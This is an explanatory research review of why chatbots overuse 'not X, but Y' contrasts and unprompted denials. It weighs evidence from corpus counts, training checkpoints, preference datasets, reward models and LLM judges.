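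Unprompted denials are very different from the cases covered by Shapira and colleagues' definition, which includes only prompts that convey a false belief. "How do I start running in the mornings?" doesn't convey one. For this explanation to work, the habit of contradicting users who are wrong would have to spread to users who have stated no position, much as mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. No study appears to have tested whether this happens.

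If training against flattery causes the habit, the habit should grow with such training and be strongest when the user states an opinion. This doesn't explain reassurances such as "You're not lazy", which tell people what they would like to hear. Flattery is a better explanation for those.

#### Reasoning aloud

Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The model writes out its reasoning, and if the final answer is correct, training makes the kind of language that led there more likely. The writer Eryk Salvaggio suspects that this training is why contrasts are so common (*It's Not Just X. It's Y*, Cybernetic Forests, 2026).

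A model that reasons by correcting its earlier guesses will often reach the right answer, so training will reward the language of correction along with the answer. Salvaggio illustrates this kind of reasoning with two friends trying to remember which day they saw a weird dog. One suggests Thursday, but the other was out of town that day. They try Wednesday, their friend's birthday, then recall that the party was on Friday and that they saw the dog on the way there. Saying "It wasn't Thursday, it was Wednesday" moved them closer to the answer even though Wednesday was also wrong.

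In the story, though, somebody had said Thursday, so every denial answers a real suggestion. When a model reasons alone, it suggests the wrong answer itself before rejecting it. If the model carried this way of talking into its reply, the result could be an unprompted denial, because the user sees only the rejection. For example, the model might have considered willpower in its private reasoning and then told the user that running isn't about willpower.

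One way to test this explanation is to check whether the rejected alternative appears in the model's reasoning before the reply. It usually should if the denials come from that reasoning, but it need not if the model has only picked up a style. Either way, the habit should grow during training on problems with checkable answers and appear first in mathematics and code. Salvaggio offers this explanation as a suspicion, without data.

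### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations could be true together. Advertising could have taught models the contrast, and raters could then have made it more common. So evidence for one explanation is seldom evidence against another, and the most useful tests are those for which the explanations predict different results. For example, if the contrast were as common before preference training as after it, raters would be an unlikely cause. If people disliked it even when judging a single pair of responses, repetition would not be needed to explain their dislike.

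| Explanation | When the habit should grow | What evaluators should prefer | Where it should be strongest | Whether context should matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters like the sound | Preference training | The contrast, for people and for reward models | Advice, essays and other writing that can impress | No, evaluators favor unlicensed denials too |
| Advertising and explanatory text | Initial training on text | No preference needed | Persuasive writing and answers to questions | Only through the kind of text requested |
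| Safe next phrase | Initial training on text | No preference needed | Descriptions that put the denial first | No |
| Trouble with opposites | Initial training on text | No preference needed | Contrasts between closely related words | No |
| Text from other models | Initial training on recent text, and SFT | No preference needed, but LLM judges may add one | Wherever earlier models used it | As little as it did for earlier models |
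| Looking honest | Training that rewards honesty | Disavowals, when evaluators score honesty | Research and other uncertain claims | Yes, more disavowals where claims are uncertain |
| Avoiding flattery | Training that penalizes agreement | Disagreement with the user | Advice and debate | Yes, more denials when the user states a view |
| Reasoning aloud | Training on checkable problems | No preference needed, since a program checks the result | Mathematics and code at first | The model's own working matters more than the user's message |

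## Which models do it, and at which training stage it appears

Most of these explanations predict that the habit will grow at a particular stage of training. To check these predictions, researchers need to compare how often finished models and their earlier versions write the contrast.

### Five commercial models in Mandarin

Peng and colleagues counted the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction in 5,285 answers from five commercial models and, for comparison, in their collection of human writing.

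| Writer | Answers containing it | Uses per 10,000 characters | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5% | 8.68 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 34.2% | 6.75 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 31.6% | 4.59 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.0% | 3.41 | 3.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 11.8% | 2.38 | 2.5 |
| People | | 0.94 | 1 |

The percentages cover all the prompts, but the densities cover only the four kinds of task for which the human texts contained the construction.

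DeepSeek's model has the highest density, although Qwen's and GPT's use the construction in more of their answers. Within any one set of answers, density depends on three things:

$$\text{density} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{A \times B}{L}$$

Here $A$ is the share of answers that contain the construction, $B$ is the average number of uses in those answers, and $L$ is the average length of all answers in characters. A model can therefore have a high density because it writes short answers or because it repeats the construction many times in a few answers.

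The human rate comes from only 38 uses in about 401,000 characters. If those uses were independent, the true rate could be from about 0.7 to 1.3 per 10,000 characters. Even at 1.3, the model with the lowest rate of the five would use the construction nearly twice as often as people.

A more serious problem is that the people weren't responding to the same prompts. Their rate was 0.2 in professional tasks and 1.3 in general question answering, so the baseline depends heavily on the mix of texts. The counting rules also differed, but this makes the gap look smaller than it is. The software counted the construction in the models' answers only if a comma came before "but", while in the human texts it also counted uses without a comma and uses spread over two sentences.

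### "Rather than" in research papers

Zamaraeva and colleagues found that "rather than" appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in English research papers on natural language processing in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. The share of papers using it at least once rose from 36% to 94%. "Instead of" fell by only 0.06 per 1,000 words, far less than the 0.86 rise in "rather than", so writers didn't simply switch from one phrase to the other.

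Other forms also became more common, though the software's false matches distort the estimates of how much. In the raw count, "X, not Y" became about four times as common. A GPT-6 model checked a sample of the matches and classified only 38% from 2019 as real contrasts, compared with 94% from 2026. Correcting for this raises the increase to about tenfold, which is steeper than the rise in "rather than".

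Nobody knows how much of the 2026 papers was written by language models, so Zamaraeva and colleagues gave several models the titles and abstracts of real papers and had them write the rest. The table shows how many times the models used "rather than" per 1,000 words in their first drafts.

| Writer | From 2019 abstracts | From 2026 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| The original authors | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
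| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |

The GPT models worked from 400 abstracts, and the Claude models from about 90 of those. In the smaller set, the original authors' rates were 0.07 and 1.11.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, used the phrase about as rarely as papers from 2019 did, while the two newer GPT models used it in every paper they wrote. This form of the habit therefore seems to have appeared in OpenAI's models after GPT-4o. It is unclear when the habit appeared in Claude, because the researchers couldn't run an older Claude model.

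The results for Claude also depend heavily on the baseline. Opus 5.5 used "rather than" about ten times as often as the 2019 authors, but slightly less often than the 2026 authors. If the 2026 authors wrote with the help of similar models, the second comparison is partly between Claude and text shaped by models like it.

Counting only one phrase can also make a model appear to improve when it has switched to another. After reading a critical review of its paper, GPT-6-sol revised the paper, and its rate of "rather than" fell slightly, from 1.98 to 1.84 for the 2019 abstracts. But its rate of "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77, so the two forms together became more common.

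### Where Claude uses the contrast less than people do

Boggia had three sizes of Claude write in several genres and compared the results with human writing. Software counted how often "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence "Not X. Y" appeared per 10,000 words.

| Genre | People | Claude | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 0.28 |
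| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the labels "human" and "model" were assigned to the texts at random. In speeches, Claude used the contrast more than twice as often as people did, mainly because of the two larger models. In informal answers, Claude used it about a sixth as often as people did.

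Neither result is firm, but the second is evidence against the view that assistants constantly contradict people, since much of what they do is answer informal questions. In seven tests with no real differences, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will give a p-value of 0.05 or less. A strict correction for seven tests requires a p-value below about 0.007, and both p-values are well above that. The figure for informal answers comes from 21 passages of a few hundred words each, so 1.3 per 10,000 words is roughly one contrast.

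The software's errors could also have produced much of the gap in informal answers. When annotators checked an Italian version, 82% of its matches in model-written text were real corrections, but only 17% of those in human text were. If the English version were equally unreliable, the true rates in informal answers would be about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for Claude. In speeches the gap would widen, to about 2.5 for people and 27 for Claude. Boggia's English software may be more accurate than the Italian version.

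The three forms also leave out "it's not about willpower, it's about habit", which has a comma and no "but", and reassurances such as "You're not broken". Claude could use both often in conversation without affecting these figures.

### Other baselines

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* measures how often contrasts such as "it's not just X, it's Y" appear on the English-language web. The rate nearly tripled, from 0.87 per 10,000 words in January 2023 to 2.36 in January 2026. Most of the increase came in the first six months, when the rate reached 1.88.

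During those months, the share of .com pages that Pew's software flagged as AI-written rose by only about one percentage point. To account for the whole increase in contrasts, the additional AI pages would have needed around 90 per 10,000 words, well over twice the rate in Claude's speeches. Such a high rate is hard to believe, so the January 2023 sample may have contained unusually few contrasts. Measured from July 2023, the increase in contrasts is about 25%.

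Zamaraeva and colleagues also describe an industry study by Druck and colleagues, which compared 10,000 web articles that people wrote before ChatGPT with articles on the same topics by nine recent models. GPT-6 Astra used "corrective framing" about 12 times as often as the human writers. This category is broad and includes "does not", which writers also use to state ordinary facts. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with Peng and colleagues' 9.2, which covers a single construction in another language.

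These measurements can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Wu and colleagues note that in September 2026 Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a less repetitive version without changing the name developers use for it. Other habits have already faded. *The Economist*, as quoted by the blogger John Gruber, reported that in August Claude was the only one of four leading chatbots that still used more em dashes than human writers.

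### Checkpoints from open models

Companies usually release only the finished version of a commercial model, so outsiders can't see when it acquired a habit. Some developers of open models also publish checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The earliest is usually the base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been trained as an assistant.

Peng and colleagues gave their Chinese prompts to 12 checkpoints from five families of open models, each with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. The density of "not X, but Y" rose after supervised fine-tuning in all five families. It rose again after DPO in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families with DPO checkpoints.

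In those two families, DPO added more than supervised fine-tuning did. For Tülu 3, fine-tuning added 0.019 uses per 10,000 characters and DPO added 0.154. For OLMo 2, the figures were 0.077 and 0.124.

But these amounts are tiny. The largest increase at any stage was 0.165 uses per 10,000 characters, or about one more use in every 60,000. The commercial models' densities ranged from 1.10 to 3.13 on the same measure. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints also used the construction less often than people did.

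Some of the increases may not reflect a real change in style. Peng and colleagues included answers that were cut off at the length limit, and when they excluded these, OLMo 2's increase from base model to fine-tuned model became a decrease. For MiMo, much of the density came from concentrated repetition. The base models also received each prompt in a plain question-and-answer format, while the later checkpoints received it in their own chat formats, so training wasn't the only difference between them. The comparisons between fine-tuning and DPO are better evidence because they don't involve this change of format.

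Zamaraeva and colleagues tested Tülu 3 on writing research papers in English. They compared the model after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training (DPO), and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. When writing from 2019 abstracts, it used "rather than" 0.04, 0.09 and 0.04 times per 1,000 words at these three stages. With 2026 abstracts, the rates were 0.44, 0.22 and 0.21. Neither series suggests that preference training or the final stage introduced the habit.

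However, this experiment could easily have missed a change. Of the 46 papers from 2026 abstracts, 11 contained the phrase after fine-tuning, 12 after DPO and 13 at the end. With so few papers, the true share could have nearly doubled or fallen by half between the first stage and the last. The papers were also much shorter than the researchers had requested, so they may have lacked sections where writers qualify their claims.

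The abstract made a larger difference than the training stage. The fine-tuned model used "rather than" about eleven times as often when it started from a 2026 abstract. It may have been imitating the abstract's style, or the newer topics may call for more contrasts. Either way, a prompt can lead a model that rarely uses the phrase to use it more.

The two studies tested the same Tülu checkpoints after fine-tuning and after DPO, but one found an increase in Mandarin and the other found none in English. The results don't necessarily conflict, since the studies counted different constructions in different tasks.

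### What the checkpoints say about raters

In the Mandarin results for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the habit grew most during preference training, which fits the rater explanation. But the increases are far too small to explain how commercial models write.

Tülu 3 is a weak test of the rater explanation, though. In its preference data, the odds of winning were only 1.09 times as high for an answer with "rather than" as for one without it, so DPO had little to amplify. By the formula from Rafailov and colleagues, that preference would raise the share of papers containing the phrase from 24% to about 43% if β were 0.1, but only to about 25% if β were 1. A comparison of 46 papers per stage would miss the larger increase about half the time and the smaller one almost always. In Mandarin, only about 3 in 10,000 of the preferred answers contained "not X, but Y", so Tülu 3 can hardly have learned the construction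 from them. It may have transferred a more general style from English.

The rater explanation fits GPT-4o less well. OpenAI had described training models on human preferences two years before it released GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o hardly used "rather than". If raters liked the phrase all along, something must have kept it rare until later. Perhaps newer models go through more rounds of preference training, or their preference data comes from different raters, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to check.

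The low rates in base models count against the explanations that models learn the habit only from text, such as web advertising, and against the theory that they write "not just" because it is a safe way to continue a sentence. For about two thirds of the prompts, Peng and colleagues used a setting that makes a model nearly always pick the most likely continuation, which should favor safe phrases. However, the experts who proposed the safe-phrase theory were talking about English, and larger base models trained on more recent text could behave differently.

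It's unclear whether learning to reason aloud makes models use "rather than" more. Training on checkable problems didn't have that effect on Tülu 3. In OpenAI's models, the phrase became common somewhere between GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers, and GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol, which do. But many other things changed in the same period, including how much AI-written text was available to train on.

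Commercial and open models also differ in size, age and training data, and any of these could explain the gap between them. The rater explanation therefore remains untested in the models that have the habit. Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that a proper test needs a model with both the habit and a known training history.

### What happens when a model is told to be honest

One experiment establishes a cause, though of a smaller effect. UltraFeedback collected about 256,000 answers from models, adding a randomly chosen principle to the model's instructions for each one. The principles asked for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, harmlessness or a stated level of confidence. Because the choice was random, Zamaraeva and colleagues could treat differences between groups of answers as effects of the instructions.

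The analysis compared the odds that an answer contained each construction with the odds under the helpfulness instruction, and adjusted for the answer's length, the model and the source of the prompt.

| Construction | Honesty | Truthfulness | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not X but Y" | 1.34 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| "rather than" | 1.15 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| "instead of" | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| "not only … but" | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

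If 5% of helpful answers contained each construction, the honesty instruction would raise "not X but Y" to 6.6% and "rather than" to 5.7%, and lower "not only … but" to 3.5%. Models asked to be honest extended fewer claims and corrected more. This partly supports the idea that contrasts are a way of looking honest.

The instruction to state a level of confidence made none of the four constructions more common. That also fits the idea that models reject stronger claims to express caution, because a model that can write "I'm 70% sure" can do so directly. But it suggests that training models to be well calibrated wouldn't necessarily encourage contrasts, as long as they could state their uncertainty this way.

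The effects are far too small to explain a sevenfold increase in research papers. The models date from 2023 and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The explanation concerns models whose *training* rewarded honesty, but these models were following an instruction, which a model can do in one answer without acquiring a habit. The count also doesn't distinguish a correction the user needed from an unprompted rebuttal.

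### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether preferences cause the habit, researchers would have to train the same model several times and change only the preferences. Peng and colleagues outline such an experiment, in which every run would start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same prompts, mix of data sources and amount of training. The researchers would edit only the preference pairs that contain the construction. They would repeat each run with different random seeds, which control chance details such as the order of the examples.

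One way to carry this out would be to prepare three versions of a dataset in which human raters favored the contrast, such as HelpSteer3:

- In the original version, the pairs stay as they are.
- In the neutral version, an editor replaces every contrast with a plain statement of similar length and content, in preferred and rejected answers alike.
- In the reversed version, the editor removes contrasts from preferred answers and adds comparable ones to the rejected answers.

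If raters' liking for the contrast causes the habit, the habit should grow after training on the original version, stay roughly level after the neutral one and decline after the reversed one. If it grows just as much after the neutral version, some other quality of the preferred answers, such as a confident tone, must be causing it.

The researchers should also repeat the experiment starting from a model whose fine-tuning examples contain no contrasts, because a habit that began with a reward can persist in those examples after the reward is removed. OpenAI saw this with its models' habit of mentioning goblins. The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

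Each trained model would then answer a set of prompts. Half would include a view the answer might need to rebut, like the message from the user who blames their willpower, and half would be plain questions. Annotators who didn't know which model wrote an answer would judge whether the prompt justified each denial. If only justified denials became more common, preference training would have taught the model to correct people when they need it. If denials became more common in answers to plain questions, it would have taught the habit people complain about.

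The researchers would need about 2,200 answers to each kind of prompt from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7% of answers. More answers wouldn't make up for too few training runs, since chance events in a run affect all its answers. The researchers should therefore compare averages across runs.

The first runs could use DPO, which would take the least compute. A second set should use a reward model and reinforcement learning, which might amplify the same preference by a different amount. A third could add training on problems with checkable answers to see whether writing out reasoning contributes. A small open model trained on 22,000 public pairs still might not behave like GPT-6 or Claude, and only their developers could repeat the experiment with the data and rewards used to train those models.

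## Whether raters and reward models prefer it

Researchers can test part of the rater explanation without training a model, by checking whether raters and reward models prefer answers that contain the contrast. If they don't, training on their choices is unlikely to have spread the habit. Some of the evidence comes from pairs of answers that raters compared for other purposes and that differ in many ways besides the contrast. In better-controlled tests, researchers edited texts to change little besides the contrast, but they showed the edited versions only to models.

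### Answers that raters had already compared

Zamaraeva and colleagues searched four public preference datasets to see whether answers containing a contrast won more often. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, which also have more room for any given phrase, so the analysis estimated the effects of the phrase and of length together:

$$\ln\frac{P(a \text{ beats } b)}{P(b \text{ beats } a)} = \gamma\,(c_a - c_b) + \lambda\,(\ln L_a - \ln L_b)$$

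Here $c$ is 1 if an answer contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't, $L$ is the answer's length, and γ and λ are the strengths of the two effects. The odds ratio, $e^{\gamma}$, is the factor by which the phrase multiplies an answer's odds of beating an equally long answer without it. An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, 1.37 means the answer with the phrase wins 58% of the time, and 0.81 means it wins 45%.

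| Form | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| "not X but Y" | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Trailing denial ("Y, not X") | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| "instead of" | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| "not only … but" | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |

Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that "rather than" made an answer more likely to be preferred in every dataset except UltraFeedback, where it made little difference to GPT-4's judgments. The effect was stronger with human raters than with model judges. HelpSteer3's human raters also favored "not X but Y", the form in the table closest to "it's not X, it's Y", but both model judges tended to prefer answers without it. HelpSteer2's figure of 1.06 for this form is too close to 1 to mean much, since that dataset is the smallest.

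These figures give little support to the idea that assistants learned the contrast from judges who reward the appearance of honesty. The judges for UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 rated honesty explicitly, yet they had the weakest preference for "rather than". But the analysis didn't separate disavowals from ordinary contrasts, so the judges could have liked disavowals and been indifferent to ordinary contrasts.

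#### Who wrote the answers

The analysis adjusts only for length, so the contrast could appear to be preferred only because better models use it more. The answers in Tülu 3's preference data come from 24 models, some presumably much better than others.

Suppose raters don't care about the phrase "rather than", but prefer one model's answers to another's 70% of the time. The better model uses the phrase in 10% of its answers and the weaker one in 5%. When only one answer in a pair has the phrase, that answer will win 57% of the time, which gives an odds ratio of 1.33. This is as large as the preferences found among human raters, even though raters in this example don't care about the phrase. A real preference would also be hard to see if weak models used the phrase most.

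The preferences also don't match the forms that became more common. HelpSteer's raters liked "instead of" about as much as "rather than", but between 2019 and 2026 the rate of "instead of" in research papers fell by about a third, while the rate of "rather than" rose sevenfold. "Not only … but" is the only form that all four datasets favor, yet its rate rose by only half. If commercial models had learned from preferences like these, training should have multiplied the odds of forms that raters like equally by similar amounts. Companies may have private preference data with a different pattern, or something besides preferences may have raised the rate of "rather than" in particular.

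#### The Mandarin construction

Peng and colleagues looked for the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction in about 650,000 pairs from the preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. In Tülu 3, 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones contained it. In OLMo 2, 253 preferred answers and 200 rejected ones did.

Adjusting for length and for the proportion of Chinese characters largely removes the excess among preferred answers. The second adjustment matters because an answer in English can't contain a Mandarin construction. If raters prefer Chinese answers to Chinese questions, the construction will appear more often in preferred answers even if the raters have no opinion about it. The adjusted odds ratios are 0.947 for Tülu 3 (95% interval 0.67 to 1.33) and 1.040 for OLMo 2 (95% interval 0.84 to 1.29).

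Both intervals include 1, so there is no clear preference. But they also include 1.25, HelpSteer3's odds ratio for the English form, so a preference of that size remains possible. The two datasets' results aren't independent, because almost all of Tülu 3's prompts appear in OLMo 2's data.

Counting every use of the construction would have been even more misleading than counting answers, because a single preferred answer in Tülu 3 contains it 41 times, more than a quarter of all uses in that dataset's preferred answers.

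### An experiment on overused words

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) showed people pairs of texts that were alike in most respects but differed in their use of words that chatbots overuse, and asked which they preferred. Their experiment is the closest parallel to a human-rater test of the contrast.

To find the words, they had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, the base model and the finished assistant, continue the same 9,853 biomedical abstracts. The assistant, whose training had included DPO, used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the base model and "underscore" about 29 times as often.

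They then had the assistant write many versions of 50 abstracts from keywords, and chose 30 pairs of versions of nearly equal length. One version in each pair contained many of the words that had become more common after training, and the other contained few. They left out versions with words that people already associate with AI, such as "delve".

Companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries there, mostly in Africa. After excluding those who failed attention checks or answered too quickly, they had 4,039 choices from 213 people. These participants preferred the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

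The evidence for this preference is weaker than the "highly significant" result Juzek and Ward report. Their main test treats all the choices as independent, although each person made about 19 of them and each pair of abstracts received about 135. Their regression allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it compares the preference with 0% instead of 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time.

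A 52.4% preference could still matter, because training can greatly enlarge a small preference. But it would be a preference for many words at once, so the effect of any single word is probably smaller.

The word "nuanced" seemed to put people off. They chose the version with more overused words 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after seeing the data, and suggest that the word may have stood out to participants. If raters turn against a phrase once they recognize it, ratings collected before it became notorious won't reflect how they would judge it now. The same could apply to "it's not X, it's Y".

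Juzek and Ward note that the construction "It's not about [X], it's about [Y]" might have affected this experiment if it appeared alongside the overused words and led raters to favor the texts containing them. They looked through the pairs and found no clear sign of this, but couldn't rule it out.

### Adding a "rather than" clause

A reward model can score any text, so researchers can give it two versions of a sentence and see which scores higher. Zamaraeva and colleagues did this with 424 sentences from research papers. For each sentence, they compared the original with a version that lacked the "rather than" clause and a version that had a neutral clause of almost the same length in its place. An invented set might be:

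- original: "We report medians rather than means."
- deleted: "We report medians."
- neutral: "We report medians for each group."

Each reward model scored each version as an assistant's reply to a user who had supplied the paper's previous sentence and asked for the next one. The neutral version was included because a reward model might favor the original just for being longer. The table gives the average difference in reward for four Skywork-Reward-V2 models, each identified by the language model it was built on.

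| Reward model | Original over deleted | Neutral over deleted | Original over neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

All four models scored the original higher than the version with the "rather than" clause deleted, but most of the gain came from having more text. A neutral clause in its place produced 54% to 70% of the gain, though every model still scored the original higher than the neutral version. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.26 means winning about 56% of the time, and a lead of 1.13 about 76%.

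A GPT-6 model rated the sentiment of each version, and the differences in reward persisted when the researchers held sentiment constant, so a more positive tone doesn't explain the remaining lead. The lead was less consistent in older writing. For sentences from 2019 papers, only two of the four models clearly preferred the original to the neutral version.

#### What the clause adds besides the contrast

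The neutral clause controls for length but not for content. "Rather than means" identifies a common statistic the researchers decided against. "For each group" adds a different detail, which may not suit the paper. A reward model could therefore score the original higher because its information is more relevant, even if the contrast itself has no effect on the score.

The original clauses came from the papers, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the replacements, which had to fit a fixed length and avoid any contrast. These restrictions may have made the replacements less natural, and a reward model could be reacting to that. Researchers could test how much the result depends on the replacement by having several people and models each write a neutral clause for every sentence.

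Some evidence suggests that reward models favor clauses that readers dislike. Two researchers judged which clauses were annoying in sentences from 2026. The clauses that annoyed one of them raised the reward more than legitimate clauses of the same length did. This difference was clear for three of the four models, but for none of them when the other researcher's labels were used. Each comparison was between a sentence with the clause and the same sentence without it, so the extra reward might be for what the annoying clauses said.

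#### Four models from one family

Each of the four reward models preferred the original to the neutral version in 67% to 71% of sentences, although the size of the lead varied widely. This close agreement is less impressive because the models share a training pipeline and could all have learned the preference from the same data.

*One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of other biases in reward models, tested three of these Skywork models. Because the three share a pipeline, differences between them can show how a bias depends on the underlying language model. The study also tested two reward models from other developers, for more variety in design and training. The results for "rather than" cover only Skywork models, so they can't show whether the preference is common or particular to Skywork.

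The pairs used to train a reward model can affect how it responds to style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which studied features such as jargon and vagueness, reports that reward models' preferences became much less skewed after further training on pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. Reward models trained on different pairs might therefore also differ in how they score answers that rebut positions the user never held.

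### Putting the denial first

Peng and colleagues tested reward models from several developers on complete answers in Mandarin. They compared each original, which contained "not X, but Y", with a version that said "Y, not X" and a version that kept only Y. For the running example, these would be:

- original: "Morning running is not about willpower, but about habit."
- reordered: "Morning running is about habit, not willpower."
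- Y alone: "Morning running is about habit."

The original and the reordered version both contain the denial, so comparing them tests only whether it should come first. Comparing the original with Y alone tests whether the denial should be there at all, which matters more for unprompted rebuttals.

To check that reward models weren't simply choosing the better answer, the researchers had another model, Tencent's HY3, score the versions on 24 aspects of general quality. The table includes only pairs with equal scores on every applicable aspect. It shows the share of these pairs in which each reward model preferred the original, excluding ties.

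| Reward model | Original over "Y, not X" | Original over Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 78% | 68% |
| Skywork | 73% | 69% |
| OffsetBias | 73% | 53% |
| ArmoRM | 55% | 69% |
| InternLM2 | 36% | 54% |

Each percentage is based on only 41 to 57 pairs, so anything from about 36% to 64% is consistent with no preference. FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias clearly preferred the denial first. ArmoRM had at most a weak preference for that order, and InternLM2 leaned toward the opposite order.

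A different set of three models scored answers higher with the denial than without it. ArmoRM was one of them, although the order hardly affected its scores. OffsetBias's scores depended on the order but not on whether the answer contained a denial. Only FsfairX and Skywork scored the original higher in both comparisons. The number of reward models that favor the construction therefore depends on the alternative it is compared with.

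Leaving out ties also makes some preferences look stronger. Skywork gave the original and the reordered version equal scores in 26 of 67 pairs. It scored the original higher in 45% of all pairs, or 73% when ties are left out.

A preference for putting the denial first can't explain every form of the habit. In research papers, the forms that grew most were "rather than" and the trailing denial, which both normally put the rejected alternative last. A reward model might also prefer the denial first because the next sentence then follows more smoothly. In "Morning running is not about willpower, but about habit. Put your shoes by the bed", the advice comes straight after "habit", which it helps to explain. In the reordered version, "willpower" comes between them.

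Editing can also introduce awkward wording, and Peng and colleagues had to repair 67 edited versions before scoring them. Matching on quality reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When HY3 scored the same text again, it gave exactly the same score 78.5% of the time, so two versions with equal scores aren't necessarily equally good.

### Whether context changes the preference

An evaluator that favors denials could still be useful in training if it favored them more when the context called for them. Training on its choices would then reward an assistant more for correcting a user who blames willpower than for rebutting one who never mentioned it. If the evaluator gave both denials the same credit, training would not teach the assistant the difference. The effect of context is therefore more relevant to unprompted rebuttals than any overall preference for denials.

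Peng and colleagues had two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, compare the original answers with the edited versions on criteria that included correctness, relevance and concision. A strong preference for the original counted as 1, a slight preference as 0.75, a tie as 0.5, a slight preference for the edited version as 0.25, and a strong one as 0. The researchers averaged these scores separately for needed, unlicensed and redundant denials.

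| Type of denial | Claude: original against Y alone | Claude: original against "Y, not X" |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | 0.632 | 0.567 |
| Unlicensed | 0.630 | 0.563 |
| Redundant | 0.638 | 0.565 |

For unlicensed denials, Claude's score was 0.630, about halfway between a tie (0.5) and a slight preference for keeping the denial. GPT's score was 0.519, barely above a tie, but its 95% interval of 0.505 to 0.535 excludes 0.5. GPT also very slightly preferred the original to the reordered version, at 0.517.

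Neither judge favored needed denials more strongly than unlicensed ones. In the comparison with Y alone, the difference between the two preferences was 0.002 for Claude and −0.002 for GPT. Claude's highest score was for keeping redundant denials, although the criteria gave it a reason to prefer the shorter version.

One of the unlicensed denials, for example, was that Lionel Messi triumphed "not because he finally won". The judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it to the reordered version because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

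Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified the unlicensed denials when told to check the context, but tended to keep those same denials when told to choose the better answer. So it could apply the distinction when asked, but apparently didn't when judging answers generally.

The five reward models were only slightly more sensitive to context. In the comparison with Y alone, they favored needed denials over optional ones (unlicensed and redundant combined) by about 0.015 standard deviations of the reward, with a 95% interval from just above zero to 0.03. The comparison with the reordered version showed no clear difference.

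#### How strong this evidence is

Deleting a denial also removes information. Someone who reads that running is about habit, "not willpower", learns more about the writer's view than someone who reads only the first part. A judge could value that information even if nobody had asked for it. The reordered version keeps the information, and Claude still preferred the original, but only about half as strongly as when the denial was deleted. The lost information may therefore explain part of Claude's preference for keeping denials.

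Length is less of a problem here than in the single-sentence tests, because deleting one clause barely shortens a complete answer. That small difference could still decide a close comparison, since LLM judges tend to favor longer answers.

Labeling errors could hide some sensitivity to context, since even trained annotators often disagreed about the labels. If a fifth of the denials in the needed group belonged in the unlicensed group, and vice versa, the measured difference between the groups would be 40% smaller than the true one. Even with perfect labels, the sample is small enough that Claude could favor needed denials by about 0.03 without the test detecting it. That effect would be weak compared with Claude's overall preference of 0.13 for keeping denials.

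The result also seems to conflict with the preference data, where GPT-4 and GPT-4o tended to reject answers containing "not X but Y". Those older judges compared English answers that differed in many ways, while the newer ones compared Mandarin answers that were almost identical. These studies can't show whether the judge, language or method made the difference. A preference for its own writing can't explain Claude's choices, since no Claude model wrote any of the answers.

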